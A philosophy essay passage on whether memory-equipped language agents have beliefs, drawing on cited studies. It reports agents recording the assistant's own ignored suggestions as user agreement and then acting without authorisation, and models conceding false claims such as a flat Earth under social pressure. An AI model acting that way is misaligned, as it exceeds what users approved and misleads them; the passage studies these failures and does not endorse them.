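Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that an agent's belief is a sentence with the right content in its memory stream, and that its desire is a sentence stating that it desires something. They compare these agents with the main theories of belief. On the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version of dispositionalism, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. The party planner seems to fit this account, because its invitations would tend to produce a successful party if its observations about the town were correct. An interpretationist can use the goal of holding a successful party to explain a day of conversations that would otherwise have little in common. On Schwitzgebel's theory, agents without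 consciousness could still be borderline believers.

They conclude that almost all the theories they discuss allow language agents to have beliefs and desires. But HKU Bulletin's *Does AI Have a Mind?* reports that Goldstein is unsure whether today's systems have them.

The proposal identifies beliefs too closely with sentences. A sentence in the stream that the program never retrieves affects nothing the agent does. The planner also acts on information that the model learned in training and that may not be in the stream, such as that people like to know when a party starts. Dispositionalists and interpretationists would do better to identify the belief with the whole pattern of behaviour that a stored sentence helps to produce.

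Someone who accepts Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view that model outputs are meaningless would go further and deny that memory entries written by a model have any content. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could answer that the theories they rely on ascribe beliefs based on what an agent is disposed to do, so its beliefs need not get their content from the meaning of its memory entries.

Another objection is that the model is writing a story about someone who plans a party, much as Roberta decides what the Ruthless Queen does next. Memory makes this objection harder to maintain, because the planner's behaviour over several days depends on what other agents happened to tell it, not on a plot the model invented in advance. But the objection still has some force, since novelists also consult notes to keep their characters consistent.

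### When a suggestion becomes a fact about the user

How stored sentences get into the store matters if they are to work as beliefs. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues published a test of whether personal agents can distinguish what a user has agreed to from what the agent only suggested. They wrote 160 scenarios, each in five versions, and spread them over 18-conversation histories spanning two to five months.

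In four versions of one scenario, the assistant offers to accept invitations whenever the user's calendar is free. The user agrees, ignores the offer and asks about something else, agrees only for friends from a painting class, or agrees but later asks to be consulted first. In a fifth version, the assistant never makes the offer. Months later, a colleague invites the user to birthday drinks. The agent should accept without asking only if the user agreed to the offer in general and has not changed the arrangement.

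Chen and colleagues ran Hermes and OpenJarvis through these histories with two different models, then examined what the agents had stored.

| Agent and model | Ignored proposals stored | Stored ones recorded as confirmed or as facts about the user | Outdated version kept after a change | Limits kept, where the proposal was stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes, Qwen | 65% | 97% | 27% | 73% |
| Hermes, DeepSeek | 22% | 86% | 47% | 59% |
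| OpenJarvis, Qwen | 41% | 98% | 0% | 11% |
| OpenJarvis, DeepSeek | 29% | 100% | 1% | 4% |

In three of the four cases, the agents did not store most of the proposals the user had ignored. When they did store one, they usually recorded it as if the user had accepted it. The other errors depended on the agent's design. Hermes often kept outdated arrangements but preserved most limits, while OpenJarvis rarely kept outdated arrangements but lost nearly all the limits.

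These records affected what the agents did. With Qwen, turning memory on made agents carry out ignored proposals more often, by 14 percentage points in Hermes and 11 in OpenJarvis, and ask for needless confirmation less often, by 24 and 12 points. In paired cases, the agent should act if the user had agreed to the proposal and ask if the user had ignored it. The agents got both right in 6 to 21 per cent of pairs with memory and 1 to 9 per cent without it. So memory helped, but the agents still usually failed to distinguish agreement from silence.

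In a related experiment, an assistant suggested choosing audiobooks read by their authors over those read by celebrities. The user replied by asking when a passport would expire. LangMem, a memory system, then stored the suggestion as the user's own preference. When the user later asked for another audiobook, all four agents that used this note followed the supposed preference without checking, and one cited it as the reason.

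An interpretationist can predict these purchases by saying that the agents believed the user preferred authors' readings. That belief would be unfounded, but the error is compatible with belief, since people also forget where an idea came from and later mistake it for something they were told. The error does count against the idea that the store records beliefs formed in response to evidence, because this one came only from the assistant's own suggestion. Saving it also did more harm than forgetting it would have.

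Better records solve only part of the problem. One user agreed to video "for calls with Leah only". Even with the full conversation available, three of four agents also set up video for a call with the user's editor, Priya. In tests with full histories, agents had the relevant evidence in view when they made 71 per cent of their errors.

Explicit labels helped more. When Chen and colleagues told a DeepSeek model which proposals users had accepted, its success on the paired cases rose from 7 to 41 per cent. They also built software that records who proposed something, whether the user agreed and where it applies, then checks this record before any consequential action. Adding this software to LangMem and a Qwen model raised success from 21 to 51 per cent and cut unauthorised actions from 44 to 8 per cent. The model and the memory system stayed the same, so here too the surrounding program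 did much of the checking.

Memory may also become harder to maintain as it grows. In *Memorizing Who, Knowing How*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave assistants a series of 25 sessions with each simulated user. Success often depended on connecting facts about the user with the right procedure for a task. Problems with such connections accounted for 60 per cent of failures in early sessions and 73 per cent in late ones. The coding agent Claude Code, using its own memory, succeeded in 21 per cent of sessions. A model the researchers trained specifically to maintain the memory store succeeded in 41 per cent.

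### Storing doubt as well as conclusions

An unqualified note can also prevent an agent from finding out that the note is wrong. In *Belief Memory*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that repeatedly gets no answer from an online service. If it stores "the service has failed", it may stop using the service and never discover that the fault was temporary.

Their system, BeliefMem, stores several possible conclusions, each with a number between 0 and 1. When new evidence supports a conclusion, the software updates its number by the rule

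new value = 1 − (1 − old value) × (1 − strength of evidence),

up to a maximum of 0.99. Suppose the conclusion that the service has failed starts at 0.7, and another unanswered request counts as evidence of strength 0.5. The value rises to 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, and a further one raises it to about 0.93. If evidence then supports a competing conclusion, the value drops to 0.25. The agent sees the competing conclusions with their numbers, so it has a reason to try the service again.

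Liao and colleagues call these numbers probabilities, but explain that they are uncalibrated confidence scores from a language model. The scores for competing conclusions need not add up to 1. The rule also treats every observation as separate evidence, although three unanswered requests might all result from the same brief fault. A single contrary observation reduces a conclusion's score to 0.25 whether one observation or fifty had supported it, whereas a rational believer would take the earlier evidence into account.

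The system still worked better than notes that record no uncertainty. In simulated household tasks, an agent using half of the stored experience succeeded about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the next best method and 22 per cent without memory. When the agent no longer saw the competing conclusions and their scores, its success fell to 52 per cent. The researchers also planted false conclusions in the store, and BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many as a conventional memory did. The scores therefore did some of what degrees of belief should do, since they changed with evidence and affected what the agent did.

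### Do a model's firmest commitments survive a conversation?

A store that can be corrected is an advantage only if the system distinguishes evidence from pressure. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested this with claims that most people would hardly consider giving up. In conversations of up to 20 turns, they urged models to accept that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that evolution is false, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain and that 2 + 2 = 5.

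They offered no evidence for any of these claims. Some messages appealed to friendship or trust. Others argued that a model only repeats patterns from its training data and so cannot know anything, or used its earlier concessions against it. The researchers counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgment, but not if it only admitted uncertainty.

All eight models available in October 2025 gave way, typically within three to eight turns. All eight successors tested in February 2026 also gave way, although some resisted appeals to friendship and held out much longer. GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat, then explained how ships and the sun would look on a flat Earth.

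The test shows that these failures can happen but doesn't measure how often they do. Sokol and colleagues recorded a failure if a model gave way in any of five attempts, and they did not put the same pressure on people. They discouraged models from playing along, but acknowledge that some may have done so without saying so. If so, GPT-4o's description of a flat Earth would be no more evidence of belief than Darwin's remarks about the aether.

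Resisting pressure is also different from revising beliefs well. Sokol and colleagues cite Belief-R, an earlier test of revision on which even large models performed near chance. The models sometimes changed their answers too readily and sometimes kept them when the evidence justified a change. Another study they cite had mixed results on whether models revise central facts less readily than minor ones.

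The models began each new conversation by rejecting the false claim again. The commitment therefore persisted in the weights, even though a single conversation could override it. Memory could remove the protection that a fresh start provides. If a program recorded the user's claim about the Earth as agreed, just as Hermes recorded proposals that nobody had accepted, a concession made under pressure in one conversation could influence answers in later ones.

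### Whose belief would the note hold?

A system with memory can keep news about Ann's office for months, and one sentence from her may be enough to correct it. As with edited weights, the correction also has to reach related facts, such as when she leaves home and where she has lunch. Inga could work out that a museum's move also changes which subway station she needs. Otto's notebook will not update its other entries, so some philosophers object that his extended beliefs could easily become inconsistent. A model can make such connections if the relevant notes are in its context window together. The model and the surrounding software have to carry out the revisions that the memory store makes possible.

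Memory also gives an observer a reason to treat separate conversations as belonging together. Ann's conversations in May and October draw on the same notes, while Ben's do not. Chalmers's threads connect the steps of one conversation, and a memory store can connect several threads, even across a change of model. But the connection is weak, because a few notes preserve much less than a transcript does, and anything unrecorded is lost.

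Stored memory is also easy to copy. If Ann transfers her notes to another company's assistant and keeps the old assistant, both will direct her to Station Road. The notes don't determine whether one believer now operates through two products or two believers share the same information.

The owner might even be Ann. Clark and Chalmers allow that computer files, a spouse or a waiter who remembers someone's favourite meals could hold part of that person's beliefs, given enough trust, reliance and access. If Ann lost her memory and depended on the assistant as Otto depends on his notebook, the note about Station Road might hold her own belief about where she works. The assistant could also rely on the same note to plan her route. Memory can make a belief last, but it cannot give an owner to a belief that has none. To decide whether the belief is Ann's, the assistant's or both, we would have to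 look at who acts on the note and who would change their mind if it turned out to be wrong.
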